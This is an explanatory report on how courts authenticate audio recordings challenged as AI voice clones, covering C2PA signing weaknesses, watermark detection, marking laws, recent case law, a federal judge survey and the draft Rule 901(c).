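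The main proposed remedy is to move more of the signing process into protected hardware. Young and colleagues want that hardware to hold the key and run the software that writes the manifest, and C2PA now requires the certificate to record how secure the signing product is. Apple has gone further by signing at the sensor. Little independent evidence yet shows that any of these measures would withstand a determined owner. A security rating helps a judge only if it predicts which devices will resist attack, and the top-rated phones did not resist it.

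### Checking a signature years later

A recorder's signing certificate may last only months, while custody disputes and appeals can last for years. If the recorder signed a file without a trusted timestamp, nobody can later show that it did so before the certificate expired, and checking software may reject the signature. According to the C2PA guide, the holder of the file can prevent this by adding a timestamp before the certificate expires. A lawyer who receives a signed recording should therefore have it checked and timestamped at once, and keep the report of the check.

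In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) presented the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They found signatures that had already lapsed. A picture from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with a member from the National Security Agency, concluded that courts and others should not yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence.

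Several of its findings matter to a court:

- Checking software does not have to find out whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate behind one of the fakes, Adobe's checking tool still called the signature valid. Another approved tool called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
- Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so somebody can replace it without detection. An honest authority issues only the current time, so a replacement can make a recording look newer than it is but not older. That would matter if the mother wanted an old quarrel to look recent.
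- The device can leave some parts of a file out of the hash. On pictures from a Pixel 10 Pro, the researchers changed the recorded location and a checking tool displayed the false one without a warning.
- C2PA approves products largely on what their makers report, without examining the source code.

The revocation check was made optional for privacy reasons. The software normally asks the certificate authority about one certificate at a time, so the authority learns that somebody is checking a file from a particular device. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend downloading a complete list of revoked certificates instead, which reveals nothing about the file. They also want C2PA to make the check compulsory, bind the timestamp to the content, protect the whole file and have independent auditors examine approved products.

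C2PA responds that certificates of this kind have secured websites and PDF documents for decades, and that its approval program and later timestamps address many of the complaints. One of the researchers, Neal Krawetz, is a prominent opponent of the system, which is a reason to read the criticism carefully, though anyone can repeat the tests. The researchers accept that the underlying cryptography is sound but object to how C2PA has put it together. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026, but the next version, in April, addressed none of the rest.

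Judges and lawyers can reduce some of these risks by asking for the full technical report instead of a green tick. The specification has codes for when the software skipped the revocation check, or when the hash excludes data other than the manifest. The report also shows separately whether the signature is mathematically valid and whether its certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The list is necessary because anyone can issue a certificate to themselves. But a small manufacturer that has not joined the program may produce authentic recordings that the software labels untrusted. Its engineer could still explain the system to the court, in person or in a Rule 902(13) certificate.

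### Forwarded and edited copies

A signed recording can easily lose its signature when somebody sends it. C2PA says in its security guidance that the system does not protect against complete removal of the manifest, which holds the signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that re-encoding a file or uploading it to most platforms strips the manifest. Goedecke gives the example of a signed picture that loses its manifest when somebody sends it as a Facebook message. Even if the mother's phone had signed the voicemail, her lawyer's copy would probably have arrived without the signature, so the remedy in her case is to go back to the handset.

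In case the original manifest is lost, engineers propose hiding an inaudible identification number in the sound, which a checker can use to look up a copy of the manifest in an online database. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, hidden numbers and a third method that recognizes similar files. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 required a matching hash and either a valid manifest in the file or a hidden number leading to one. A messaging app that recompresses a recording changes its hash, so the hidden number could lead an examiner to the record of the original but would not prove that the copy was faithful. Young and colleagues recommend showing such lower-confidence results to forensic investigators but not to the general public.

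### Recordings without a signature

Almost every genuine recording in a court file today is unsigned, because the device could not sign it or because somebody forwarded the file. Suppose that 98% of genuine recordings and 99.9% of fakes arrive without a signature. A missing signature is then only 1.02 times as likely for a fake, which is almost no evidence of forgery. But suppose a recording supposedly came straight from a device that signs by default, and only 5% of genuine files from that model lack a signature. A missing signature is then about 20 times as likely for a fake, and the proponent should have to explain it.

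Judges and jurors may hold a missing signature against a recording even when the device that made it could not sign. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more skeptical of unsigned media as signatures become common, and mention people who record human rights abuses without access to signing tools. A parent with an old phone would be in the same position. Treating a recording as suspect because it lacks a signature would penalize people for owning cheap or old equipment and give opposing parties a new way to dismiss genuine evidence.

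### Watermarks from voice generators

Some companies that generate speech mark their output instead, with a watermark that listeners can't hear. A simple version adds a secret pattern to the sound:

y[n] = x[n] + α · w[n]

Here x is the speech, w is a random-looking series of +1s and −1s, and α sets how loud the pattern is. To look for the watermark, the company's detector multiplies the recording by the same series and takes the average:

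score = (1/N) Σₙ y[n] · w[n]

In unmarked speech, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, leaving a random error of about σ/√N, where σ is the typical strength of the speech and N is the number of samples. In marked speech, the score is close to α. The forty-second voicemail has 320,000 samples, so the random error is about σ/566. If α is 1% of σ, the score is 5.7 times the random error, which would almost never happen by chance. If phone compression removed four-fifths of the pattern, the score would fall to 1.1 times the random error, too low to distinguish from chance. Newer systems use neural networks to choose the pattern, but it must still be too quiet to hear and strong enough to survive compression.

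Young and colleagues point out that malicious content from open-source models won't carry watermarks, and they cite research in which attackers removed watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly with little loss of quality. So a missing watermark does not show that a recording is real. Suppose half of all clones come from services that add a watermark, and telephone and messaging compression destroys 60% of those watermarks. Then 80% of clones have no readable watermark, and a genuine recording is only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely as a clone to lack one.

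Finding a watermark is much better evidence. If the detector wrongly finds one in 1 of every 10,000 genuine recordings, a positive result is 0.20 / 0.0001 = 2,000 times as likely for a clone as for a genuine recording. But there may be an innocent explanation. If the mother's lawyer cleaned up the voicemail with an AI noise-reduction tool, the tool might have marked its output as AI-modified. Somebody could also do this on purpose to discredit a genuine recording. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, and their example is a real photograph with a trivial AI edit, which a careless checking site would label as AI-generated. In either case, the solution is to test the earliest copy, because a watermark in the lawyer's file but not on the handset was added later.

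*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* explains that a file can have a valid manifest and a watermark that contradicts it. An examiner who finds such a contradiction has a specific reason to ask how the file was made.

### Laws that require marking

California has passed a law, AB 853, that applies to recorders as well as generators. It covers any "capture device", which according to Mayer Brown (2025) includes voice recorders and mobile phones with microphones. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3*, as published by Public.Law, manufacturers must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they record, giving the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. The device must embed this disclosure by default, so far as technically feasible.

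The duty applies only to devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state on or after January 1, 2028, so most recordings in court will not come from such devices for years. The disclosure may also be weak evidence. Young and colleagues warn that rules like this one, which refer to widely adopted specifications, could lead platforms to display ordinary unsigned metadata that anyone can alter. A date in such metadata would be no more reliable than the date on the mother's exported file.

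California's older rules for generators, as Young and colleagues describe them, require providers from August 2026 to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated or altered content and offer the public a tool for detecting content from their systems. The father's expert could easily run the voicemail through each provider's tool, although a negative result would prove little for the reasons above. From January 2027, large online platforms must detect standard provenance data and, where feasible, keep it. That would help someone in the mother's position only if the app she used counts as such a platform.

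The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. As passed, the Act set a start date of August 2026 and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Korea requires providers to tell users clearly when realistic voices come from AI, and China requires labels on such content and forbids removing them. India's government proposed in 2025 that a label cover a tenth of a recording's duration.

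California's law says that disclosures in AI-generated content must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues say permanent disclosures are beyond current technology, since novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. Duties on providers also don't apply to a forger who uses free software at home. To close part of that gap, *California AB 853*, as published by ETO AGORA, will from January 2027 prohibit websites that host AI systems from knowingly offering one that fails to add the required disclosures. This may make unmarked voice-cloning models harder to find, but people who have already downloaded one can keep using it.

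## Recordings challenged as deepfakes in court, 2023 to 2026

Digitally signed recordings are still too rare to settle many disputes, so judges have decided claims of voice cloning under the ordinary rules of evidence. They have usually admitted the recording, often based on testimony from someone who knows the voice. A few fakes have been exposed, either because they were crude or because the other side found records that contradicted them.

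### Voices that a witness recognized

In *United States v. Khalilian*, a federal prosecution, the defense asked the judge to exclude a recording in which the defendant appeared to make threats, arguing that somebody could have deepfaked it. According to Mitchell, who reviewed rulings on alleged deepfakes for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the prosecution said that a witness familiar with the defendant's voice could confirm that the recording sounded like him, and the judge replied, "That's probably enough to get it in."

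The judge was applying Rule 901 as courts usually read it. The defense had argued only that the recording could be fake, and a reasonable juror could have believed the witness. But the testimony would not have ruled out a fake, since a good clone would probably sound like the defendant too. The judge made the remark during argument, and it does not bind other courts.

A federal court in Virginia ruled on March 18, 2026, in *Burnley v. Valentin*. John Rodgers Burnley had accused his neighbors and the police of harassment, and the parties settled. One settlement barred Burnley from contacting the employers of a neighbor, Jeffrey Walburn, about Walburn. In June 2024 a caller who gave his name as Tyrone Jackson told Walburn's new employer, Livewire, that Walburn was stealing materials, had a drug habit and sold drugs. Walburn obtained a recording of the call and asked the court to enforce the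 settlement.

Burnley objected that nobody had authenticated the recording under Rule 901(a), and that the voice was either someone else's or an AI clone of his own. Walburn had filed two sworn declarations. In one, a Livewire manager who had received the recording certified that the court had the original or an exact duplicate. In the other, Walburn said he had known Burnley for about five years, had often heard him speak, and believed the caller was Burnley. Magistrate Judge Mark Colombell held that the declarations established how the recording was made and received, and he was satisfied that it was authentic and not materially altered. eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

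Before ruling, the judge held a hearing on March 4 about the recording's authenticity and the caller's identity, and listened to the recording in court. When Burnley cross-examined Walburn about how he had recognized the voice, Walburn answered, "I have ears." According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Contract* (2026), the judge found that Burnley had made the call for three reasons: Burnley had declined to deny it under oath, Walburn knew his voice, and Burnley had sworn in an earlier affidavit that he had contacted Walburn's previous employer, FedEx, in 2023 with nearly identical accusations.

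The declarations and the voice recognition do little to rule out a cloned voice. The FedEx affidavit is better evidence because it shows that Burnley had made the same accusations before. Walburn is also unlikely to have staged the call, since he would have had to tell his new employer that he was a thief and a drug dealer.

Burnley's refusal to testify may be the most useful evidence. Suppose that 95% of people whose voices were cloned would deny the call under oath, that 60% of real callers would falsely do the same, and that everyone else would refuse to testify. A refusal is then 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 times as likely from a real caller, while a sworn denial is only 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.6 times as likely from an innocent person. Swearing that he never called would therefore help the father in the voicemail case only a little, but refusing could hurt him badly. American judges can draw this inference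 in civil cases, but prosecutors can't use a defendant's silence against him in a criminal trial.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, criticized the ruling because deepfakes can fool people who know a voice personally. He thinks the judge would have benefited from draft Rule 901(c), which would require the party offering a recording to prove that it is more likely than not genuine once the other side has produced evidence that AI fabricated it. The draft rule would probably not have changed the result, because Burnley offered no such evidence and the judge, who was deciding the facts himself, already believed that Burnley was the caller.

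### Recordings made by police and companies

In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a federal case in Nevada, the plaintiff sued a casino after an altercation with its security staff. He claimed that police body-camera footage and the casino's surveillance footage contained "deepfake insertions" of a few words he had never said, and he pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. Because he made the claim in a motion accusing the other side of evidence tampering, he had to prove it by a preponderance of the evidence.

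The police department's systems administrator swore that the department could not add audio or video to its footage. A forensic analyst hired by the casino's owner reported that the casino's files were authentic. The judge watched the footage privately, found no sign of alteration and denied the motion in 2026, noting that the plaintiff had offered nothing to rebut the two experts. The analyst's report was the stronger evidence, because the administrator could vouch only for the department's system, and anyone with an exported copy could edit it elsewhere.

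The defendant in *United States v. Martinez*, a California prosecution, asked to inspect the equipment that had captured his wiretapped calls, to help prove that some of the recordings were altered or AI-generated. The judge refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process that produced them and showing that it gives accurate results. The defendant could still argue fabrication to the jury. Capra objects that jurors should not hear such an argument without evidence to support it. But an inspection was one of the few ways the defendant could have found that evidence, so a judge who refuses one and also bars the argument leaves him almost no way to challenge the recordings.

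Judges disagree about whether deepfakes should make them stricter with recordings that nobody claims are synthetic. The defendants in the South Dakota murder case argued that a neighbor had deleted parts of her home camera's footage, not that it was synthetic. Favro writes in *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* that a voice on the soundtrack yelled "Run him over" and that prosecutors relied on the footage repeatedly in their closing argument.

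On July 14, 2026, the Eighth Circuit declined to rehear *United States v. Belt*. Judge Erickson, who had not sat on the original panel, dissented. He wrote that because of rapid advances in AI video, "courts should be more stringent in considering foundation", and that the trial judge should have excluded the clips unless a witness could explain the camera and the missing segments. Judge Kelly would also have reheard the case. Testimony about the device would help detect deletions or a file generated on a laptop and passed off as camera footage, but not a cloned voice played aloud near the camera.

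### Does a matching detail still prove anything?

Courts admit many recordings because a witness recognizes something in them, such as a room, a tattoo or a voice. In 2026 the highest courts of Iowa and New York disagreed about how much that recognition counts when a party claims the recording is a deepfake.

In the Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, clothing and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand. The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. The court held that her testimony was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what prosecutors claimed. Brown notes that the justices acknowledged the growing risk of convincing fakes but would not treat speculation as a genuine question about this video.

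New York's Court of Appeals had reached the opposite result in February. In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case, one side offered videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The court held 4 to 3 that nobody had properly authenticated them. The videos accurately showed much of the home, but the majority reasoned that forgers usually start from real pictures of a place and change only what they need to. It called matching such details to a witness's observations "a more suspect form of authentication". It also cited the technical skills of a party who had held the videos.

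Judge Singas, dissenting, argued that the majority had let speculation about one man's "technical savvy" outweigh the evidence, and that any litigant could now demand expert testimony simply by alleging a deepfake. Judge Troutman asked how anyone could disprove an unfounded accusation if circumstantial evidence was not enough.

The majority's reasoning applies even more directly to sound, because a clone reproduces exactly the feature that a witness recognizes. Its emphasis on technical skill is less convincing, because cloning a voice takes so little skill that it no longer helps identify likely forgers. The better question is who held the file and had a reason to fake it, which in the voicemail case would be the mother. But most people with genuine evidence of abuse are in the same position, so a court that excluded recordings on that ground alone would exclude many real ones.

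In the Ontario case *R v Medow* (2025), the defense questioned the authenticity of audiovisual evidence of an altercation between the accused and the police. Merminod and colleagues report that Justice Brock Jones took judicial notice of realistic deepfakes, meaning that he accepted their spread as a fact without requiring proof, but declined to infer that anyone had altered this video to incriminate the accused. He warned other judges not to let the separate hearing on authentication become meaningless as fakes improve. In 2021, a judge of Ontario's appeal court had already suggested that some electronic evidence might need an expert.

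Most American courts that have faced the question have taken an approach closer to Iowa's than to New York's. Maryland's highest court, discussing deepfakes in *Mooney v. State* (2024), said that the party offering the evidence "need not rule out all possibilities that are inconsistent with authenticity". FindLaw describes the courts' approach as moderate.

### Fakes that parties offered as real

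*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, is one of the first known cases in which a court caught a party offering a deepfake as real evidence. The plaintiffs submitted two videos that supposedly showed a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with another video of the witness and found that the accent, rhythm, volume and word choice differed greatly. The speaker in the suspect videos was monotone, did not pause where a person would, and had mouth movements that did not match the words. In September 2025 the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' case as a sanction.

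The ruling is better evidence of the judge's limits than of her ability to spot a fake. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that she lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to investigate them. Capra called the videos one of the worst deepfakes ever. A better clone would have had no obvious differences for her to list, and judging by listening tests, she probably could not have heard the subtle ones.

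*Deepfake Photos Admitted* (Berman, 2026) describes how a convincing fake came to light in *Adams v. Anderson*, a Kentucky dispute between divorced parents over time with their children. On July 30, 2025, the mother testified that she had taken a child to an urgent care center, and the judge admitted her photograph of a prescription bottle. The father then asked the center and the pharmacy for their records. Neither had any for that time, and two weeks after the hearing he asked the court to punish the mother. She responded with more documents, which he said were also fake.

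At the next hearing the mother's lawyer told the judge that her testimony and the documents were false or altered. She pleaded guilty to contempt of court, admitted lying, and received 45 days in jail. The Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld the sentence in May 2026. The father had called the photograph altered or AI-generated, but nobody had to examine it to determine which, because the records of two businesses with no stake in the case were enough.

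Fake evidence can lead to an indictment before any judge sees it. In *United States v. Hernandez*, a federal case in western Texas, an informant pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after giving the government false audiovisual evidence that led a grand jury to indict an innocent person. Prosecutors later got that indictment dismissed without explaining why, and the details came out in open court only when the judge sentenced the informant in January 2026.

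### What 931 federal judges reported

Rulings like these are a poor guide to how often the problem arises, because many disputes never lead to a ruling. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. On January 15, 2026, it sent a questionnaire to all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialist courts, and 931 (45%) had responded by the end of the month.

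Fifteen of the judges surveyed, fewer than 2%, said a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio item before them as a deepfake. Ten had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Of the thirteen who were district or magistrate judges, nine said the challenges arose only in civil cases.

The center could trace only four of the disputes. In one, an expert's report arrived too late for the court to consider. Another was about zooming in on a clip, not the kind of manipulation that worried the committee. The third was the Texas informant's case. For the fourth, the court's files showed no sign of a dispute.

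Of the seventeen judges who had faced a deepfake challenge and answered the question, eight had required the challenger to make some initial showing. Examples included a reason to think the pictures were fake, or proof that a man had never been to the place where a picture showed him. Among judges who had not faced a challenge, 82% said they would require an initial showing. Of those who described what the showing should be, 42% wanted a small amount of evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35% wanted a reason that went beyond speculation. Only 3% would require an expert.

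Among judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55% favored amending the authentication rules, compared with five of the fifteen who had faced one. Judges may find these disputes manageable once they meet them, but the difference could also be due to chance. If 55% of all judges favored a change, a random group of fifteen would contain five or fewer supporters about 8% of the time. In May 2026, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the committee declined to advance either draft Rule 901(c) or its draft on machine-generated evidence.

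The low count does not show that fakes are rare. The center asked judges about challenges, so its count would include baseless attacks on genuine recordings but miss fakes that fooled everyone. Federal judges also seldom hear custody disputes or requests for protective orders, where a single threatening voicemail can matter most. Judge Erica Yew of the Santa Clara County Superior Court in California told NBC News that she thinks fake or modified evidence is much more common than public reports suggest. She knew of no central place where courts could report it.

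Judge Scott Schlegel, of a Louisiana appeals court, told NBC that his wife, who has many recordings of his voice, could clone it and take a threatening message to any courthouse. In his opinion, a judge asked for a restraining order would sign it "every single time". Courts can often issue a temporary order before the accused person has had a chance to challenge the recording.

### The liar's dividend

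The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend in 2018. It works by changing what people believe about recordings in general. Suppose a juror thinks that one disputed recording in a hundred is fake. A lawyer then explains how cheap voice cloning has become, and the juror now thinks it is one in five. The juror's estimate of the chance that the recording in the case is genuine falls from 99% to 80%, although the juror has learned nothing about that recording. In a criminal trial, this drop might be enough for reasonable doubt. The State Bar of Wisconsin lists jurors' growing distrust of all digital evidence as a separate problem from false claims about particular items.

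Judges can limit the effect with Rule 403, which lets them exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defense had made no effort to connect it to the case. The father's lawyer could avoid that mistake by using the father's own online videos and a cloning service to which the mother subscribed, which would clearly connect the demonstration to the voicemail.

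Judges can also stop lawyers from making the argument without evidence. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because its lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Other judges have been more permissive. At the trial of Guy Reffitt over the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, a defense lawyer asked an FBI agent whether AI had manipulated a video already in evidence. According to Mitchell, the judge allowed the questions even though the lawyer could not support the theory. The defendant in *Amyda* was also able to tell his jury, without evidence, that the video was fake.

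Parties have used the same tactic before trial. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the plaintiff asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing the safety of its Autopilot software was authentic. Tesla refused, saying that Musk's fame made him a target for deepfakes. The court rejected this argument because accepting it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for things they had actually said.

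Courts punish forgers more heavily than people who falsely call a recording fake. The plaintiffs in *Mendones* lost their case and the mother in Kentucky went to jail. Burnley must pay Walburn's legal fees, but only because their settlement awards fees to whoever wins. To punish a false denial, a court would have to find that the person knew the recording was genuine. Professional rules require lawyers to have a factual basis for their claims, as Mitchell points out, but those rules do not bind the many people who go to family court without a lawyer.

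Ed Cheng, another law professor, argues that courts need no special rule for deepfakes. If fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting recordings on their own and will judge the person who presents them, as they would any other witness. Capra replies that forgers would fool many jurors before that happened, and that general distrust would apply equally to genuine and fake recordings. Cheng is right that a juror in 2026 should trust an unsupported recording less than a juror did in 2006. But Capra's second point is also right, so judges still need to press the parties for evidence about the particular recording.

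### Fakes admitted and genuine recordings lost

Any test strict enough to stop fakes will also exclude some genuine recordings. Suppose a court required evidence beyond voice recognition, such as a carrier's records, before admitting a disputed recording. Suppose this kept out 80% of fakes, but also 30% of genuine recordings, because the records no longer existed or the proponent could not afford to get them. The overall effect would depend on what share of disputed recordings were fake.

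| Share of disputed recordings that are fake | Fakes kept out | Genuine recordings lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 297 |
| 1 in 10 | 80 | 270 |
| 1 in 4 | 200 | 225 |
| 1 in 2 | 400 | 150 |

If fewer than about 27% of disputed recordings are fake, the stricter test would exclude more genuine recordings than fakes. No court knows the real share, and *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum*, points out that no foolproof way exists to tell authentic recordings from AI-generated ones. A judge or jury can still disbelieve a fake that is admitted, but they can't give any weight to a genuine recording that is excluded. This difference favors admission, especially when a judge decides the case without a jury.

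Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, reports an argument against raising the authentication threshold, partly because it is unclear what a higher threshold would currently stop. Judges could instead follow a minority of courts and refuse to let a witness authenticate a recording unless she was at the scene. This rule would be severe for voicemails, since the only people involved are the caller and the recipient. It would also be hard to reconcile with Rule 901(b)(5), which lets a witness identify a voice she has heard only on a recording.

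Rule 104(b) allows a judge to admit evidence on condition that the proponent supplies the missing proof later, so the judge in the parents' case could admit the voicemail provisionally. She could hear the message, ask the father under oath whether he denies making the call, and give both sides a few weeks to get the carriers' records before making any lasting order about the child. If she needs to protect the child in the meantime, she can make a temporary order that expires unless the records support the mother. The father in Kentucky needed only two weeks to find out that the prescription had never existed, but by then the photograph was already in evidence.

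## Federal rules drafted but not adopted, 2023 to 2026

The federal judges who ruled on these recordings had no special rule for deepfakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering whether to add one since October 2023, and it has drafted two rules. Rule 901(c) would apply when one side has evidence that the other side's exhibit is an AI fake. Rule 707 would apply when a party offers acknowledged AI output, such as a detector's score, without an expert. In early December 2026, neither draft was in force or open for public comment.

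Changing a federal rule takes years. The evidence committee sends its draft to the Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules committees and decides whether to publish it for comment. The final text then needs approval from the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can still block it. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the evidence committee, pointed out in May 2026 that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 1, 2028, even if public comment began that summer.

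### Rival proposals for suspected deepfakes

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer, sent the committee one of the earliest proposals. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) quotes its text. The party opposing an item of evidence would have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated it. If it did, the party offering the item would have to show that its "probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect", meaning that it would help the jury more than it would unfairly harm the opponent.

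Rule 403 also has judges weigh probative value against unfair prejudice, but it favors admission, while Grimm and Grossman's test would favor exclusion for suspected deepfakes. Their test would be hard to apply to the voicemail because both probative value and prejudice depend on whether the message is genuine. If the father left it, it is some of the best evidence in the case, but if he did not, it proves nothing about him and could lead to him losing his child. A judge who thought there was a 40% chance it was genuine could reasonably decide either way.

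Grimm and Grossman also objected to the word "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9), which covers evidence from a process or system, and would require the process to be valid and reliable instead. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* includes their comparison with target shooting, in which valid shots center on the bull's-eye and reliable shots land close together. A detector that scores the voicemail "86% fake" every time is reliable in that sense, but it isn't valid if it mistakes telephone compression for synthesis. According to EDRM, Daniel Capra, the committee's drafter, liked neither proposal.

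Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed that judges instead of juries decide whether evidence is authentic. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* (November 2024), she said that studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, and that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand". Listening experiments support her point about jurors, but legal training gave no advantage in the experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier. The better argument for relying on judges is that they can order a party to produce records and can hear experts before a jury hears the recording.

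Delfino (2025) sent the committee a revised proposal that tried to balance rigorous authentication against the burden on litigants. She argued that methods courts now accept, including witness testimony and metadata checks, may not reveal AI manipulation.

### The committee's draft Rule 901(c)

In November 2024, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered a version of Rule 901(c) for "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence" but decided to wait, according to the UIC Law Library. The committee's report of May 17, 2026 included a revised draft that covers only items that generative AI has fabricated, in whole or in part.

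The draft has two steps. The party who calls an item a deepfake must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". This is the same low standard that Rule 901(a) applies to the proponent. The opponent must offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fake, but doesn't have to convince the judge that it is. A lawyer who merely says "deepfake" has not met this standard, and the proponent can authenticate the item in the usual way. The drafters did not want every party with a video or recording to have to prove that it was real.

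If the opponent makes that showing, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A judge who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the father left the voicemail should normally admit it today, but under the draft she would have to exclude it once he had offered evidence of cloning.

At this second step, testimony from a witness who knows the voice would not ordinarily be enough. Rule 901(b) lists testimony from a witness with knowledge among its examples of how to meet the low standard, but under the draft, none of the listed methods would automatically meet the higher one. The drafters reasoned that a person with knowledge may honestly believe that a deepfake is genuine.

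The listening experiments show that such testimony may add little. Barrington's listeners were only 1.2 times as likely to recognize a speaker in a genuine recording as in a clone. Suppose the judge puts the chance that the voicemail is genuine at 40% after hearing the father's evidence, and the mother then testifies that she recognizes his voice. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the 40% to 44%, which is still too low. The mother knows the father far better than those listeners knew the speakers, so her testimony may be worth more, but the ratio would have to reach 1.5 to bring the judge to 50%.

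The draft would also apply to items that a party authenticates with a certificate under Rule 902. The mother could not avoid the inquiry by having an examiner certify that her lawyer's copy matches the file on her phone.

Even if the voicemail passed the judge's test, the father could still tell the jury that it was a clone, as he can now. Furman compared this with confessions. Before the jury hears a confession, a judge decides whether the police coerced it, but the defendant may still argue coercion to the jury.

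### Notice and the limit to generative AI

Under the draft, a challenger who intends to present evidence of fabrication must give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge orders otherwise. Without notice, a proponent might first learn of the deepfake claim during trial and may have no time to find an expert or a phone record. Committee members agreed in May to simplify the wording so that all the other parties would get notice. They decided not to require written notice because a discussion at a pretrial conference might be enough.

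Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from the clause, because defendants do not want to reveal their trial strategy. Another member answered that the rules of criminal procedure already require some notice from the defense. Furman conceded that judges do not always enforce notice as strictly against defendants as against the government.

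The draft's limit to generative AI is harder to defend. Capra said it was deliberate, because other fakes are much easier to detect. But a person who never spoke the words usually cannot know how the recording was made. The father in the British custody case could have testified that he never made the threats without knowing whether the other side had used a cloning tool or an audio editor. Under the draft, he would have needed evidence of generative AI to get the stricter inquiry. A spliced recording would remain under the old rule even if it was equally misleading.

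Furman asked whether the rule should cover every claim of fakery, which would remove the need to define generative AI. Capra replied that this would disturb settled law, including the law on social media posts. The committee still wants advice on whether to cover all AI. The current definition describes a system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. Committee members found this definition difficult, and one said he could not tell what the drafters meant it to cover.

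### The voicemail under each rule

If the parents were in federal court, where these rules would apply directly, the result would depend on how the father responded to the voicemail.

| The father's response | Current Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| His lawyer says that anyone could have cloned his voice | The mother's recognition is enough | The same, because he has no evidence of fabrication |
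| He says that his cousin made the call | The mother's recognition is enough | The same, because the draft covers only AI fabrication |
| He shows that his phone made no such call and that she paid for a cloning service that week | The mother's recognition is probably still enough | The judge excludes the message unless the mother proves that it is more likely than not genuine |

In the last case, the mother would need to explain the missing call record and the payment. Records from her handset and her own carrier might show that a call came from the father's brother's phone, and the brother might testify that the father borrowed it. She might also show that she used the cloning service for her job. That evidence could persuade the judge, but if her carrier had already deleted its records, the judge might exclude a genuine message.

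The father might offer only a sworn statement that he never called. Furman thought a sworn denial might make it fairly easy to shift the burden to the proponent, but Capra said the judge would still have to find the evidence sufficient. The father's statement could support a finding that he did not speak, since a reasonable person might believe him, but it does little to show that generative AI was involved. A judge who insisted on evidence of AI would reject the statement as incomplete, while one who thought a clone was the only realistic alternative might accept it.

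This detail could decide whether the draft does more good than harm. Take the earlier example of 1,000 disputed recordings, 100 of them fake, and a stricter test that keeps out 80% of the fakes and 30% of the genuine recordings. Assume again that 95% of cloning victims would deny the call under oath, as would 60% of real callers. Independent evidence of fabrication, such as a missing call record, is harder to find. Perhaps 60% of cloning victims could produce some, compared with 10% of real callers.

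| When the proponent must meet the higher standard | Fakes kept out | Genuine recordings lost |
|---|---|---|
| In every dispute | 80 | 270 |
| After a sworn denial | 76 | 162 |
| After independent evidence of fabrication | 48 | 27 |

If a denial alone is enough, the draft would exclude about twice as many genuine recordings as fakes. If the opponent must offer independent evidence, it would exclude more fakes than genuine recordings but still admit 52 fakes. The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. An initial showing does little to separate fakes from genuine recordings if liars can make it as easily as honest people.

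Shapiro raised the opposite difficulty, asking how an opponent could ever produce evidence of a good deepfake if nobody can detect one. Capra acknowledged the problem but said that the device a file came from, or its place among genuine items, could reveal that it was fake. For the voicemail, this means the father would usually need access to the mother's phone before he could make his initial showing.

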